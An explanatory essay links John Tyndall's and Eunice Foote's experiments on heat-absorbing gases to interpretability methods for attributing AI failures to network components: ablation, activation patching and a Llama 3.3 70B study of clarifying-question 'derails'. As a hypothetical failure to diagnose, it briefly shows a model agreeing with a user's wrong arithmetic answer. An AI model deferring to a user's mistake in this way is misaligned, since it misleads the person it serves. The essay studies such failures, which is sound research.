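# Attributing a large effect to a small component: Tyndall's absorbing gases and failures in AI systems

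## What Tyndall was looking for, and what researchers look for in a neural network

John Tyndall, an Irish-born physicist at the Royal Institution in London, worked out between 1859 and 1863 which gases in the air absorb radiant heat, which travels as rays, such as from a fire to a face across the room. Physicists now call most of what he studied infrared radiation. He found that gases that make up a very small part of the air, chiefly water vapour, account for nearly all the absorption. Climate science rests in part on that result, which is also an early example of an *attribution*, a claim that one component of a system causes an effect or a stated amount of it.

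Researchers who study AI systems make claims of the same form. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. When it confidently states falsehoods or helps with a request it should refuse, researchers try to find the part that causes the failure, and sometimes they report that this part is tiny. To judge such a report, readers have to ask much the same questions that Tyndall's critics asked him, beginning with what exactly he claimed.

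### The problem Tyndall inherited

By the 1850s several physicists held that the atmosphere keeps the ground warm, and they had a rough idea how. Sunlight passes easily through air and warms the ground, which then gives off invisible heat. Air stops more of this heat than of the sunlight. Scientific American's *The Hidden Figure in Climate Science* traces the idea from the Swiss physicist Horace Bénédict de Saussure in the 1760s, through the French mathematician Joseph Fourier in the 1820s, to the French physicist Claude Pouillet in the 1830s. Tyndall names all three, along with the Cambridge mathematician William Hopkins, at the start of *The Bakerian Lecture* (1861), his main paper on the subject.

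Fourier had calculated that sunlight alone could not keep the Earth as warm as it is. In the modern calculation, the Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and must radiate the same amount to stay at a steady temperature. A simple radiating body gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting σT⁴ equal to 240 gives T ≈ 255 K, or −18 °C. *Benchtop Global-Warming Demonstrations Do Not Exemplify the Atmospheric Greenhouse Effect* (Bell, 2019) compares this with the real average before the industrial revolution, which was about 288 K, or 15 °C. The atmosphere accounts for the difference of 33 degrees.

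Nobody knew which part of the atmosphere absorbed heat. Tyndall could cite two earlier experimenters, and they disagreed. The Italian physicist Macedonio Melloni, who had a sensitive electrical heat detector, inferred that 18 or 20 feet of air absorbed no heat he could perceive. A Dr Franz of Berlin sent heat from an oil lamp through a three-foot tube and reported that the air in it absorbed 3.54 per cent. Franz also reported that carbonic acid, the period's name for carbon dioxide, absorbed less than oxygen, when in fact it absorbs more. Tyndall attributed the problem to the glass ends of the tube.

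### What he found

Tyndall described the effect before he found its main cause. On 10 June 1859 he told an audience at the Royal Institution that "the atmosphere admits of the entrance of the solar heat, but checks its exit". Stand-Up Economist points out that many online citations wrongly place that sentence in the 1861 paper. Hecht notes in *Something's a-Foote with Climate Science History* (2020) that the written summary of the 1859 work mentions only coal gas, which Victorians burned for lighting, and that Tyndall did not measure moist air until 20 November 1860.

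Tyndall found that gases making up a small part of the atmosphere account for most of its absorption of radiant heat. In *On Radiation through the Earth's Atmosphere*, a lecture of January 1863, he put oxygen and nitrogen at about 99½ per cent of the atmosphere. (Chemists had not yet discovered argon, which makes up nearly one per cent of dry air and also absorbs no infrared.) Radiant heat passes through oxygen and nitrogen almost as it does through a vacuum, but water vapour, carbon dioxide and other compound gases absorb it strongly. Tyndall estimated that ordinary air held about one particle of water vapour for every 200 of oxygen and nitrogen, and that this one particle absorbed about eighty times as much as the 200 together.

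Tyndall saw the divide between weak and strong absorbers as one between elements and compounds. A mixture of oxygen and nitrogen, such as air, absorbs weakly, but nitrous oxide, a compound of the same two elements, absorbed about 250 times as much as air at the same low pressure. Likewise, a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen absorbs little, while their compound, ammonia, absorbs a great deal. A chemist who had listed only the elements present could not have located the cause, because the absorption depends on how the atoms are joined. The molecule is therefore the smallest unit to which one can sensibly attribute it.

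When Tyndall wrote about the atmosphere, he stressed water vapour. The 1861 paper calls it the chief influence and extends the point to carbon dioxide in a single sentence. In the 1863 lecture, Tyndall calls water vapour a blanket, more necessary to England's plants than clothing is to people, and mentions carbon dioxide only in a list of what the air contains. His biographer Roland Jackson, quoted in The Jordan Times article *No 'eureka moment'*, says that even the claim about water vapour took some twenty years to be fully accepted, and that carbon dioxide "didn't feature". Carbon dioxide became central later, through Svante Arrhenius's calculation of 1896 and then the work of the English engineer Guy Callendar. Hecht recounts that in 1938 Callendar calculated that the rise in carbon dioxide over the previous fifty years was enough to explain the rise in global temperatures.

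### Eunice Foote's experiment

The American scientist and women's rights campaigner Eunice Foote compared how gases warm before Tyndall did. *Eunice Newton Foote's nearly forgotten discovery* (Shapiro, 2021) describes how she sat in the audience in Albany, New York, on 23 August 1856 while Joseph Henry of the Smithsonian Institution presented her work to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Readers of *Scientific American* had been arguing about whether the density of the air explains why valleys are warmer than mountain tops, and Foote had set out to test this.

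Foote used an air pump and two glass cylinders, each four inches across and thirty long, with thermometers inside. Ortiz and Jackson (2020), in *Understanding Eunice Foote's 1856 Experiments*, reconstruct the design as a series of paired comparisons: thin air against compressed air, dry against damp, and common air against carbon dioxide, each in shade and in sun, with readings every two or three minutes. Dense air warmed more than thin air, damp air warmed more than dry, and carbon dioxide warmed most. The first readings in the sun for common air and carbon dioxide were both 90 °F. Three readings later, the air was at 100 °F and the carbon dioxide at 120 °F. In a further comparison, Foote reported 104 °F for hydrogen, 106 °F for common air, 108 °F for oxygen and 125 °F for carbon dioxide. From this she concluded, "An atmosphere of that gas would give to our earth a high temperature".

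Foote's thermometers showed that the contents of one cylinder got hotter, but not why. Ortiz and Jackson list three processes that may all have been at work. The gas may have absorbed some of the sun's own infrared as it came through the glass. The sun may have heated the glass, which then warmed the gas by contact. The warm glass may also have given off longer-wavelength infrared, which the gas then absorbed. Only this last process starts the greenhouse effect. Foote also did not measure the pressure of the gases, so she could not separate the effect of carbon dioxide's nature from the effect of its added weight. Her paper names both as causes of warming.

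A classroom demonstration shows how easily warming caused by a gas's density can be mistaken for warming caused by absorption. Bell set plastic cups under a lamp and poured carbon dioxide into one and argon into another. Argon is nearly as dense as carbon dioxide but absorbs no infrared. Both cups warmed in a similar way, because the heavy gas stopped cooler air from mixing in. Foote's cylinders were closed, so her gas cannot have kept out the surrounding air in exactly this way. But she still needed a control like argon, which no chemist isolated until 1894.

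Raimondi (2023), in *Eunice Foote's Experiments*, goes further and rejects her result. In his simulation of the cylinders, the air reached 40.3 °C and the carbon dioxide 40.2 °C, and he argues that her carbon dioxide ended hotter because it began hotter. This objection is weaker than it looks, because her readings for the two gases differed by at most four degrees Fahrenheit in the shade, compared with twenty in the sun. Raimondi also treats the four rows of her table as separate trials, when they are successive readings from one trial, and the heat flows he lists for his model leave out the gas's absorption of infrared, which is the effect in dispute. His simulation supports only the narrower claim that heat passing through the wall by contact should not, on its own, make carbon dioxide hotter than air.

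Researchers disagree about whether Tyndall knew of Eunice Foote's work. In 1859 he wrote that on the action of gases other than air "we are not, so far as I am aware, possessed of a single experiment", a line that Quartz quotes. Jackson (2020), in *Eunice Foote, John Tyndall and a question of priority*, concludes that he appears not to have known of her work. The American researcher John Perlin thinks he did. According to Hecht, Perlin points out that Tyndall was an editor of the *Philosophical Magazine*, which reprinted a paper by Foote's husband Elisha from the same issue of the American journal that carried hers. Hecht adds that Tyndall failed to credit other people too, among them the Swiss physicist Daniel Colladon. This evidence shows that Tyndall had an opportunity to see Foote's paper, and perhaps that he had a habit of not crediting others, but it doesn't establish that he knew of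 her work. Ortiz and Jackson found only two brief European summaries of her paper, in British and German publications, and no sign that anyone there followed them up.

Foote was the first to show experimentally that carbon dioxide and water vapour warm more than dry air does, and the first to suggest that changes in such gases could change the climate. Tyndall was the first to show that these gases absorb the kind of infrared rays the ground gives off.

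### The parts of a neural network

Foote and Tyndall could test gases one at a time in a cylinder. A neural network does not come already separated into components, so much of the work is deciding what counts as a part.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the network. A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The calculation then runs through a stack of *layers*. Each layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds its result back in. Engineers call the running sum that passes from layer to layer the *residual stream*. For one token, with x₀ as the starting list, it grows like this:

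xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + aₖ + mₖ

Here aₖ is what the *attention heads* of layer k contribute and mₖ is what its *neurons* contribute. An attention head carries information from one token to another. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head can carry forward the fact that "keys" is plural, so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result.

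Because contributions add, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and run the rest of the calculation. The effects on behaviour don't necessarily add, though. Later layers take the running sum as input, so changing an early term also changes the later ones.

A list x of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and many properties seem to correspond to a *direction* in that space. If d is a vector of length one in that direction, x · d measures how far x extends along it, and x − (x · d)d is x with that part removed. A *feature* is a property the network has learned to represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous". The network often represents one feature with many neurons and uses the same neuron for many features. Cataloguing neurons can therefore mislead researchers, as cataloguing elements would have misled Tyndall, because the cause may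 be a combination of them.

Other possible causes lie outside the network. Its *training data* is the text from which it first learned to predict the next token, and a small subset of that text may matter more than the rest. Developers usually then let the model produce answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This score, the *reward signal*, may come from human raters, another model or an automatic test. When the model is in use, its *prompt* supplies instructions and context, and the software around it may provide *tools*, such as web search or the ability to run code. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Companies now set several agents to work together, so an error by one may appear in another's output.

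A *component* is any part of a system that someone can alter separately, such as a gas in a mixture, or a weight, a head, a direction, a batch of training text, a reward signal or an agent. Some components take much more work to alter than others. Switching off a head requires running the model again, while properly removing a batch of training text requires retraining it. A *failure* is a specified unwanted behaviour together with a way of measuring it. For example, "The model agrees with the user's wrong answer on 30 of these 100 arithmetic questions" describes a failure, because a second researcher can change something and count again. "The model is dishonest" is too vague to meet this definition.

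### Four questions inside one

The question "How much of the effect is due to this component?" can mean at least four different things, and the answer can be "none" under one meaning and "all" under another. Let E(S) be the effect measured when only the components in the set S are present, and let N be the full set of components.

The *removal effect* of a component i is E(N) − E(N without i), the amount by which the measured effect falls when someone removes only i. Suppose a hallway has two smoke alarms, either of which would wake the household. If someone takes the battery out of one, the other still wakes everybody, so the first alarm's removal effect is zero. Tyndall made a removal claim in the 1863 lecture when he said that taking the water vapour out of England's air for one summer night would kill every plant that frost can kill. He could not carry out that removal, but researchers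 can do the equivalent inside a network, which they call *ablation*.

A component's *addition effect* is the change that appears when it is added to a system that lacks it. In a house with no alarms, the household sleeps through a fire. With one of those alarms installed, it wakes, so the alarm's addition effect is the whole effect. Climate papers use the strict version, a component acting alone, which is E(i alone) − E(nothing). Tyndall measured this kind of effect whenever he pumped his tube empty and let in a single gas. With two alarms, the removal effects add up to zero and the addition effects add up to twice the actual effect. Both sums are correct, but neither can be used to work out how much of the waking is due to each alarm.

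An *allocated share* is the part of the total effect assigned to each component, and it depends on the rule used to divide the total. Suppose three people share a taxi along one road and get out at different points. Alone they would have paid £10, £20 and £30, and the shared fare is £30. An equal split charges each of them £10. If they instead divide the fare for each stretch of road among those still in the car, they pay about £3.33, £8.33 and £18.33. Both sets of shares add up to the fare, and measuring the road can't show which is right. Tyndall also used a rule when he credited water vapour with at least thirteen times the absorption of the air itself. He subtracted the other contributions from the total, which is reliable only if the gases do not absorb the same rays.

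*Sensitivity* is how much the behaviour of the whole system changes when a component changes by a given amount. A traffic planner who knows that lorries make up a tenth of the vehicles on a motorway still cannot tell how much longer journeys will take if the number of lorries rises by a tenth. The increase would hardly lengthen journeys on an empty road but might add half an hour on a nearly full one. RealClimate (2007), a blog on climate science, similarly uses a simple model of the atmosphere to argue that climate sensitivity can be determined only from changes to the system, because models with very different sensitivities can have identical flows of energy before anything changes. Tyndall was making a claim about sensitivity when he said that every variation in water vapour must change the climate, but he conceded that the extent of the effect remained doubtful. He could not measure that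 extent with his tube, but Arrhenius estimated it for carbon dioxide in 1896.

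## Removing the suspected component and putting it back

In his basic experiment, Tyndall sent radiant heat through an empty tube, then let in a gas and measured how much less heat reached the far end. When he first tried this with air, he saw no difference.

### The apparatus

In that first version, a cube of hot water stood at one end of a tin tube and a *thermopile* at the other. A thermopile produces an electric current when one face is warmer than the opposite one. A *galvanometer* shows the strength of that current by moving a needle over a dial. With the tube pumped empty, the needle stood at 30 degrees. Tyndall let in dry air and watched the needle through a magnifying lens, but it did not move. Oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen had no visible effect either. He varied the water's temperature so that the needle started anywhere between 10 and 70 degrees, and the result was the same.

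The problem was that the dial became less sensitive at higher readings. Tyndall explained in *On the Absorption and Radiation of Heat by Gaseous Matter* (1862) that a reading of 20 degrees stood for 20 units of heat, but a reading of 80 degrees stood for 710, because the needle becomes harder to move the further it has swung. He later found that air absorbs about a third of one per cent of the heat. At a reading of 20 degrees, that is a loss of 0.07 of a unit, which is too little to see. At 80 degrees the loss is more than 2 units, which would be easy to see if the needle were near zero, but at that height even a loss of 15 or 20 units hardly moved it. He therefore needed a large flow of heat while the needle stayed near zero.

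He got both by using the thermopile's other face. He put a second source of heat behind it and moved a screen until both faces received the same amount. The needle then rested at zero, however much heat was flowing. A shopkeeper's balance works the same way. If equal sacks of flour sit on the two pans, removing a spoonful from one tips the beam, although a scale weighing the whole sack might not register the loss.

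By November 1860 Tyndall had a version of the apparatus he trusted. The heat came from the blackened face of a copper cube full of boiling water. He had discarded fourteen weeks of measurements with hotter sources because he could not keep those sources steady enough. The heat first crossed a chamber he had pumped empty so that no gas could cool the hot face. Cold water flowing round the chamber stopped the metal from carrying heat to the next part, a plate of rock salt. Rock salt seals a tube but lets radiant heat through, whereas Melloni had found that a tenth of an inch of glass stops all the heat from a source as hot as boiling water. The heat then travelled down a polished brass tube four feet long and out through another plate of salt, and a metal cone gathered it onto the thermopile. A second hot cube warmed the thermopile from behind.

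To test a gas, Tyndall emptied the tube, balanced the two sources, let the gas in and read the needle. His unit was the heat that moved the needle from 0 to 1 degree. About 308 units came through the empty tube, and dry air absorbed about one of them.

### Taking the vapour out

On 20 November 1860 Tyndall compared two samples of laboratory air. He passed one through sulphuric acid, which takes up water, and caustic potash, which takes up carbon dioxide. This sample absorbed about 1 unit, while the untreated air absorbed 15. The difference of 14 units came from everything the chemicals had removed, including a little sulphurous gas from the lamps that heated the cubes. After allowing for the carbon dioxide and lamp fumes, he calculated that the water vapour absorbed at least 13 times as much as the treated air.

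Such a test depends on the removal working, and sometimes it didn't. When Tyndall repeated the comparison in September 1861, untreated air moved the needle 30 degrees and supposedly dried air moved it 26, which suggested that moisture hardly mattered. He then found that he had connected the tubes in the wrong order, so the air passed through the acid and then picked up moisture again from the wet potash. When he corrected the order, the reading fell below 5. He also tried an old tube of calcium chloride, another drying agent. Air from that tube moved the needle 40 degrees, more than undried air did, because the old chemical was shedding a fine powder into the air while drying it.

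### Putting it back

If absorption falls when air is dried, the drying may have removed something else along with the water. Tyndall dealt with this in *On the Relation of Radiant Heat to Aqueous Vapour*, which he submitted in November 1862. He first purified laboratory air until it absorbed less than 1 unit. He then sent it through two U-shaped tubes full of clean broken glass wetted with distilled water. The air could pick up only water vapour there, and the vapour absorbed 90 times as much heat as the air that carried it.

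In another version, Tyndall repeatedly removed the vapour and let it return in the same tube. He took off the salt plates, to address a suspicion that damp salt was absorbing the heat, and left the tube open at both ends. With ordinary air inside and the needle at zero, he fed dry air gently into the middle of the tube from a rubber bag and drew the ordinary air out with a pump. More heat now got through, and the needle moved to 41 degrees. When he stopped, moisture slowly spread back into the dry air and the needle returned to zero. More dry air moved it to 41 degrees again. Air passed over wet glass, which was damper than the room air, moved it 15 degrees the other way. Tyndall wrote that he had repeated these experiments hundreds of times.

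### Why "90 times" can mislead

Between 1860 and 1862, Tyndall's figure for the absorption of water vapour rose from 13 times that of air to 30, then 60, and finally 90. The figure is a ratio, V/D, where V is the absorption of the vapour and D is that of dry air. It rose because D shrank as he got better at purifying air. Over five days in September 1861, the reading for untreated air stayed near 30, while the reading for dried air fell from a little under 5 to less than 1, which was enough to raise his ratio from 6 to 30.

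When D is close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio greatly. If the vapour absorbs 30 units and the dry air absorbs 1, give or take half a unit, the ratio could be anything from 20 to 60. Oxygen and nitrogen absorb almost none of this heat, so with perfect measurements the ratio would have had no useful upper limit. Tyndall partly recognized this in 1862, when he wrote that purer gases would only enlarge the differences in his table.

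Expressing the absorption as a share of the total heat avoids this weakness. In the open tube, the vapour absorbed 50 units out of 1,200, or 4.2 per cent. On 27 October 1862, with the salt plates back on, it absorbed 66 units out of 1,085, or 6.1 per cent. An error of half a unit would change either percentage by about 0.05 percentage points. The two shares differ partly because the vapour filled only the middle of the open tube but the whole length of the closed one, and partly because Tyndall measured them on different days.

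The ratio of 90 shows that the vapour, not the oxygen or nitrogen, does nearly all of the absorbing, and the share shows that four feet of ordinary air stops about a sixteenth of the heat. Reports about AI systems also need both figures, because "Removing this component cut failures tenfold" could describe a fall from 50 per cent to 5, or from 2 cases in 10,000 to 0.2.

### The method of difference

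The English philosopher John Stuart Mill had described the logic of such tests in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the *method of difference*. An investigator compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. If the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. In Mill's example, a bird suffocates when someone takes it from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas, and only the gas around it has changed.

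Mill warned that the cause may work only in combination with circumstances that both cases share. He also warned that the effect may come from the means used to make the change. The old calcium chloride, for example, dried the air but filled it with powder.

The test of November 1860 does not meet this standard, because the two samples differed in carbon dioxide as well as in water. Tyndall made up for this with what Mill calls the *method of residues*, subtracting the effects of the known causes and attributing the rest to the remaining cause. Mill thought such evidence incomplete until someone could obtain the remaining agent and test it separately. Tyndall did this for water vapour with the wet glass.

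### Choosing a matched case in a network

Researchers apply the method of difference to neural networks too. They begin with a failure and look for a matched case without it. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the network that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian picks out the parts that register the language.

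A badly chosen match can therefore hide the cause. Suppose a user writes, "I think 17 × 6 is 112. What is it?" and the model answers 112. A researcher might use the same message with the correct figure, 102, as the match. Comparing the two would reveal the parts of the model that represent the user's number, but it would miss whatever makes the model defer to the user, because the user offers an opinion in both messages. To find that, the researcher needs a match in which 112 appears but nobody endorses it.

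The choice of measurement can also hide an effect, as Tyndall's dial did. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a component adds 2 to a token's logit, it multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. A token that started at 50 per cent rises to 88 per cent, but one that started at 99 per cent rises only to 99.9. A researcher watching the probability might conclude that the component did nothing in the second case. Heimersheim and Nanda place most trust in the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, which changes by 2 in both cases. Counts of right and wrong answers can also mislead, because a component may contribute to every answer without determining whether it is right.

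### Removing a component from a network

Tyndall could pump his tube empty, but a network has no equivalent of a vacuum. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that no value of a component's output represents the component's absence, so a researcher who removes the output must replace it with something else. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the four usual replacements. When the suspected component is a direction, researchers use a fifth method, projection.

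| Method | What replaces the component's output | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Later layers treat zero as absence |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | The constant part of the output does not matter to the failure |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input | The other input is a fair example of a case without the failure |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least harm to the model's performance | The component's contribution is whatever no constant can replace |
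| Projection | h − (h·v)v, the same values h with the part along direction v set to zero | The property lies along v, and zero is a neutral position on that line |

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose an attention head adds between 9 and 11 to some quantity, depending on the prompt, and 10 on average. Zero ablation removes this whole contribution, while mean ablation removes only the variation around 10. If later layers rely on the constant 10, the head will look vital under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, draws this distinction and treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

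Ablation can also add a signal of its own. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show this with pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which is which. Zero lies further from 6 than 2 does, so setting the neuron to zero gives the later layers a stronger "false" signal than the false statement itself. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value v on one scale:

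λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the pair, and Δ is the other statement's value minus this one's. The untouched neuron is at λ = 1, a neuron with no information about truth is at 0, and a neuron with the other statement's value is at −1. In the example, zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, twice as far from 0 as a full swap. On the false statement it gives +2, so an ablation meant to remove the neuron's signal doubles it. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, zero, mean and resample ablation all gave values of λ that varied from pair to pair and that no experimenter had chosen. Mean ablation came close to λ = 0 on average, but not for each pair.

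How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. In *Through the Looking Glass*, researchers removed the components they had identified as producing a prediction, and zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When they instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. The figure for zeros is inflated because some components normally make the model's answer less likely, and zeroing everything else removes their effect too.

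Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so the researcher also needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the parts that seemed responsible for a task, and separately removed the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the suspected parts) / accuracy of the intact model

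If a model scores 90 per cent intact, 80 without the random parts and 35 without the suspected ones, necessity is 0.5. Many of the sets Li and Subramani tested passed this test. They then tried a harder comparison, removing the parts identified for a different task. When the parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, this did almost as much harm as removing the task's own parts. Across six tasks and five models, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with one way of identifying the parts and 5.4 with another. Individual neurons were much more specific to their task. So if a failure stops when a researcher removes a large part, the model may have lost something it needs for many tasks, and a comparison with removing random parts would not reveal this.

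### Patching in both directions

Researchers who have a matched pair of prompts don't have to invent a replacement value. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and save a component's output. They then run the model on the other prompt, replace the same component's output with the saved value, and see how the answer changes. They usually repeat this for every component of interest.

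The researcher can copy values in either direction. In *noising*, the researcher copies a value from the run without the failure into the run with it. If the failure stops, the value it replaced was necessary for the failure. This corresponds to drying the air. In *denoising*, the researcher copies a value from the failing run into the run without the failure. If the failure appears, the value was sufficient to produce it there. This corresponds to passing dry air over wet glass. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that supply reward signals, offers both methods and recommends zero ablation when the researcher has no matched pair.

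A component can pass one test and fail the other. Some safe-deposit boxes open only with two keys. Each key is necessary, because the box stays shut without it, but giving one key to someone who has neither won't open the box. The two smoke alarms are the reverse case, since each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both arrangements in networks and show that noising alone would miss components that work like the alarms, while denoising alone would miss components that work like the keys.

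A component can also be sufficient to produce an effect even if the cause begins elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Copying only the neuron's value into a run on other words is enough to produce "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's output. Copying only the head's output is not enough, although the network needs that output to complete the phrase.

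Researchers can also patch a single direction, v. If a and b are the component's values in the two runs, they replace b with b + (a·v − b·v)v, which changes b only along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that the patched direction can appear to explain a behaviour that the network normally produces through a different mechanism.

### A worked case: clarifying questions from Llama

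*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested both removal and addition on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Llama received 100 everyday requests, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." In 42 cases it asked for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali calls this a "derail", a label that also covers off-task replies. A panel of language models judged each reply, and the most common label was used. Asking a question first is sometimes right, so calling it a failure is debatable, but judges can recognise and count it.

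Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before Llama generated any text, then averaged these values separately for the requests that led to derails and for the rest, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is the direction v. The calculation used 50 of the requests and the values at layer 40, halfway through the network.

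The removal test used the other 50 requests. While Llama wrote its replies, Jalal-Kamali projected out the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers might otherwise add it back. A comparison run removed a random direction in the same way. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the two halves and repeated the procedure.

| Derailed replies | Untouched model | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
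|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second test half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first half, 14 requests changed from a derail to another kind of reply and 2 changed the other way. In the second half, 18 changed away from a derail and none towards one. If removal made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and splits this uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000 for the first half and 8 times in a million for the second. The two halves also produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

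A ratio would mislead in this table too. In the first half, removing the fitted direction prevented 12 derails and removing the random one prevented 2, a ratio of six. In the second half, the figures are 18 and 0, so the ratio is infinite. The counts out of 50 change much less between the halves.

The random direction is a weak comparison because removing it takes away very little of the residual stream. The stream has 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1 at layer 40, so its component along a random direction is typically only about 12.1/√8192, or 0.13. Its component along the fitted direction is probably much larger. Removing the random direction still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first half and 44 of the 50 in the second, while removing the fitted direction changed all 50 in each half. A better comparison would be to remove a direction that accounts for as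 much of the stream as the fitted one but represents something else. This would resemble Li and Subramani's test with parts from another task.

Jalal-Kamali also added the direction to the stream at layer 40. At the strongest setting, derails on the first test half rose from 40 to 86 per cent, and an equally strong push in the opposite direction reduced them to zero. This shows that the direction can produce the behaviour. But the push had a length of 12, about as long as the stream, whereas Tyndall returned an ordinary amount of moisture to his air. A closer parallel to his test would be to copy the direction's natural value from a derailed reply into the run for a request that Llama answered.

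Such a test would need matched requests, which this study did not have. The requests that led to derails differed from the others in many ways, and some may have been vaguer. To check this, Jalal-Kamali trained a simple classifier to predict derails from Llama's internal values. It was 87 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 72 per cent using the internal values of a much smaller model that had never produced these replies. The direction may therefore partly represent how vague the request is. The removal test is sounder on this point because it compares the same model on the same requests, with and without the direction.

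Across the two halves, 12 of the 44 original derails still occurred after the removal, and 2 new ones appeared. The direction, at least as Jalal-Kamali removed it, was therefore not necessary for every derail. Another part of the network may be able to produce a clarifying question without it. The removal may also have been incomplete, since 50 requests give only an estimate of the direction. If the two estimates are the same true direction with independent errors, their cosine similarity of 0.82 implies that projecting out either one leaves about 18 per cent of the signal.

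A third possibility follows from Ahmad and colleagues' argument about zero. Projection sets the stream's position along v to zero, but that position may usually be below zero when Llama answers normally. If so, the projected stream would still lean slightly towards asking a question. The strong push in the opposite direction left no derails in the first half, which fits this explanation, but a large enough push might also override a separate cause. Setting the position to its average for answered requests, instead of to zero, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

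## Ruling out the apparatus as the cause

If an effect disappears when a researcher removes a component, the component may have caused the effect, or removing it may have disturbed the equipment. Gustav Magnus, a physicist in Berlin, suspected that Tyndall's result for water vapour came from his equipment. Magnus had compared dry and moist air in his own apparatus and found hardly any difference in absorption. Each man attributed the other's result to a faulty instrument.

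### Faulty equipment and impure samples

Tyndall knew how easily an apparatus could produce a false effect, because his galvanometer had done so before he measured any gas. With no current flowing, the needle should have rested at zero, but it settled as much as 30 degrees to one side. At first he pulled it back with a small magnet, which hid the fault and made the instrument less sensitive. A coil from another maker reduced the error to 5 degrees. Tyndall then held pieces of the new wire near a magnet. Magnets weakly repel pure copper, but this one attracted the wire, which was covered in green silk. When he stripped off the silk, the magnet repelled the bare wire, so the dye must have contained iron. He had the wire covered again in white silk, and the needle returned to zero.

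Later Tyndall let chlorine into the brass tube, and the needle stayed 40 degrees from zero after he had pumped the gas out. The chlorine had tarnished the brass, which now reflected less heat towards the thermopile. Other vapours might also have changed how the brass reflected heat, though less obviously, so he repeated his measurements in a tube with soot-blackened walls, where reflection hardly mattered. Nine vapours ranked in the same order of strength in both tubes, but four others changed places, which he blamed on impurities.

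Tyndall had reason to suspect impurities. Two chemists had each given him a sample of "methylic alcohol". The purified sample absorbed 84 units of heat, and the other absorbed 203. In *On the Absorption and Radiation of Heat by Gaseous and Liquid Matter* (1864), he reported a similar problem with ethylene, which absorbed about 67 per cent of the heat when a colleague made it by one method and 77 per cent when it was made by another. Measurements of a component can therefore differ because the samples differ, even when they have the same name.

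Franz measured the absorption of air at 3.54 per cent, about ten times Tyndall's figure. Tyndall's explanation was that the glass ends of Franz's tube absorbed most of the lamp's heat and became hot enough to radiate towards the thermopile. Cool air entering the tube chilled the glass, so less heat reached the thermopile, as if the air had absorbed it. Franz's other results fit this account. As Tyndall pointed out, Franz found the same "absorption" in a tube of 450 millimetres as in one of 900, although twice as much absorbing gas should stop more heat. Franz also found no difference between air and carbon dioxide, but he had expected transparent gases to behave alike, so this didn't make him doubt his apparatus.

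### The objections to Tyndall's result

Magnus and others offered several explanations for the apparent absorption by water vapour. Tyndall answered them with separate tests.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The salt plates at the ends of the tube become damp and absorb the heat | Inspect the plates, then repeat the experiment without them | The plates looked dry, and the absorption remained without them |
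| Moisture settles on the tube's walls, which then reflect less heat | Use air far too dry for dew to form, then do without the tube | Absorption was proportional to the amount of vapour, and remained in the open air |
| London air contains soot or laboratory fumes | Collect air from seven other places | The vapour absorbed 60 to 70 times as much as the air carrying it |
| The air between tube and thermopile has already removed the rays that dry air absorbs | Reduce the gap to a twentieth of an inch | Dry air still absorbed almost nothing |

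Inspecting the plates was the weakest of these tests. Tyndall took them out in front of Magnus while the tube still held moist air, and drew a dry handkerchief across them without leaving a mark. But a surface can look dry and still carry water. Tyndall had found that an invisible film formed inside his glass tube overnight, and the first dry air he let in each morning picked up enough vapour from it to move the needle 50 degrees. The test without plates was much stronger because it removed the suspected cause.

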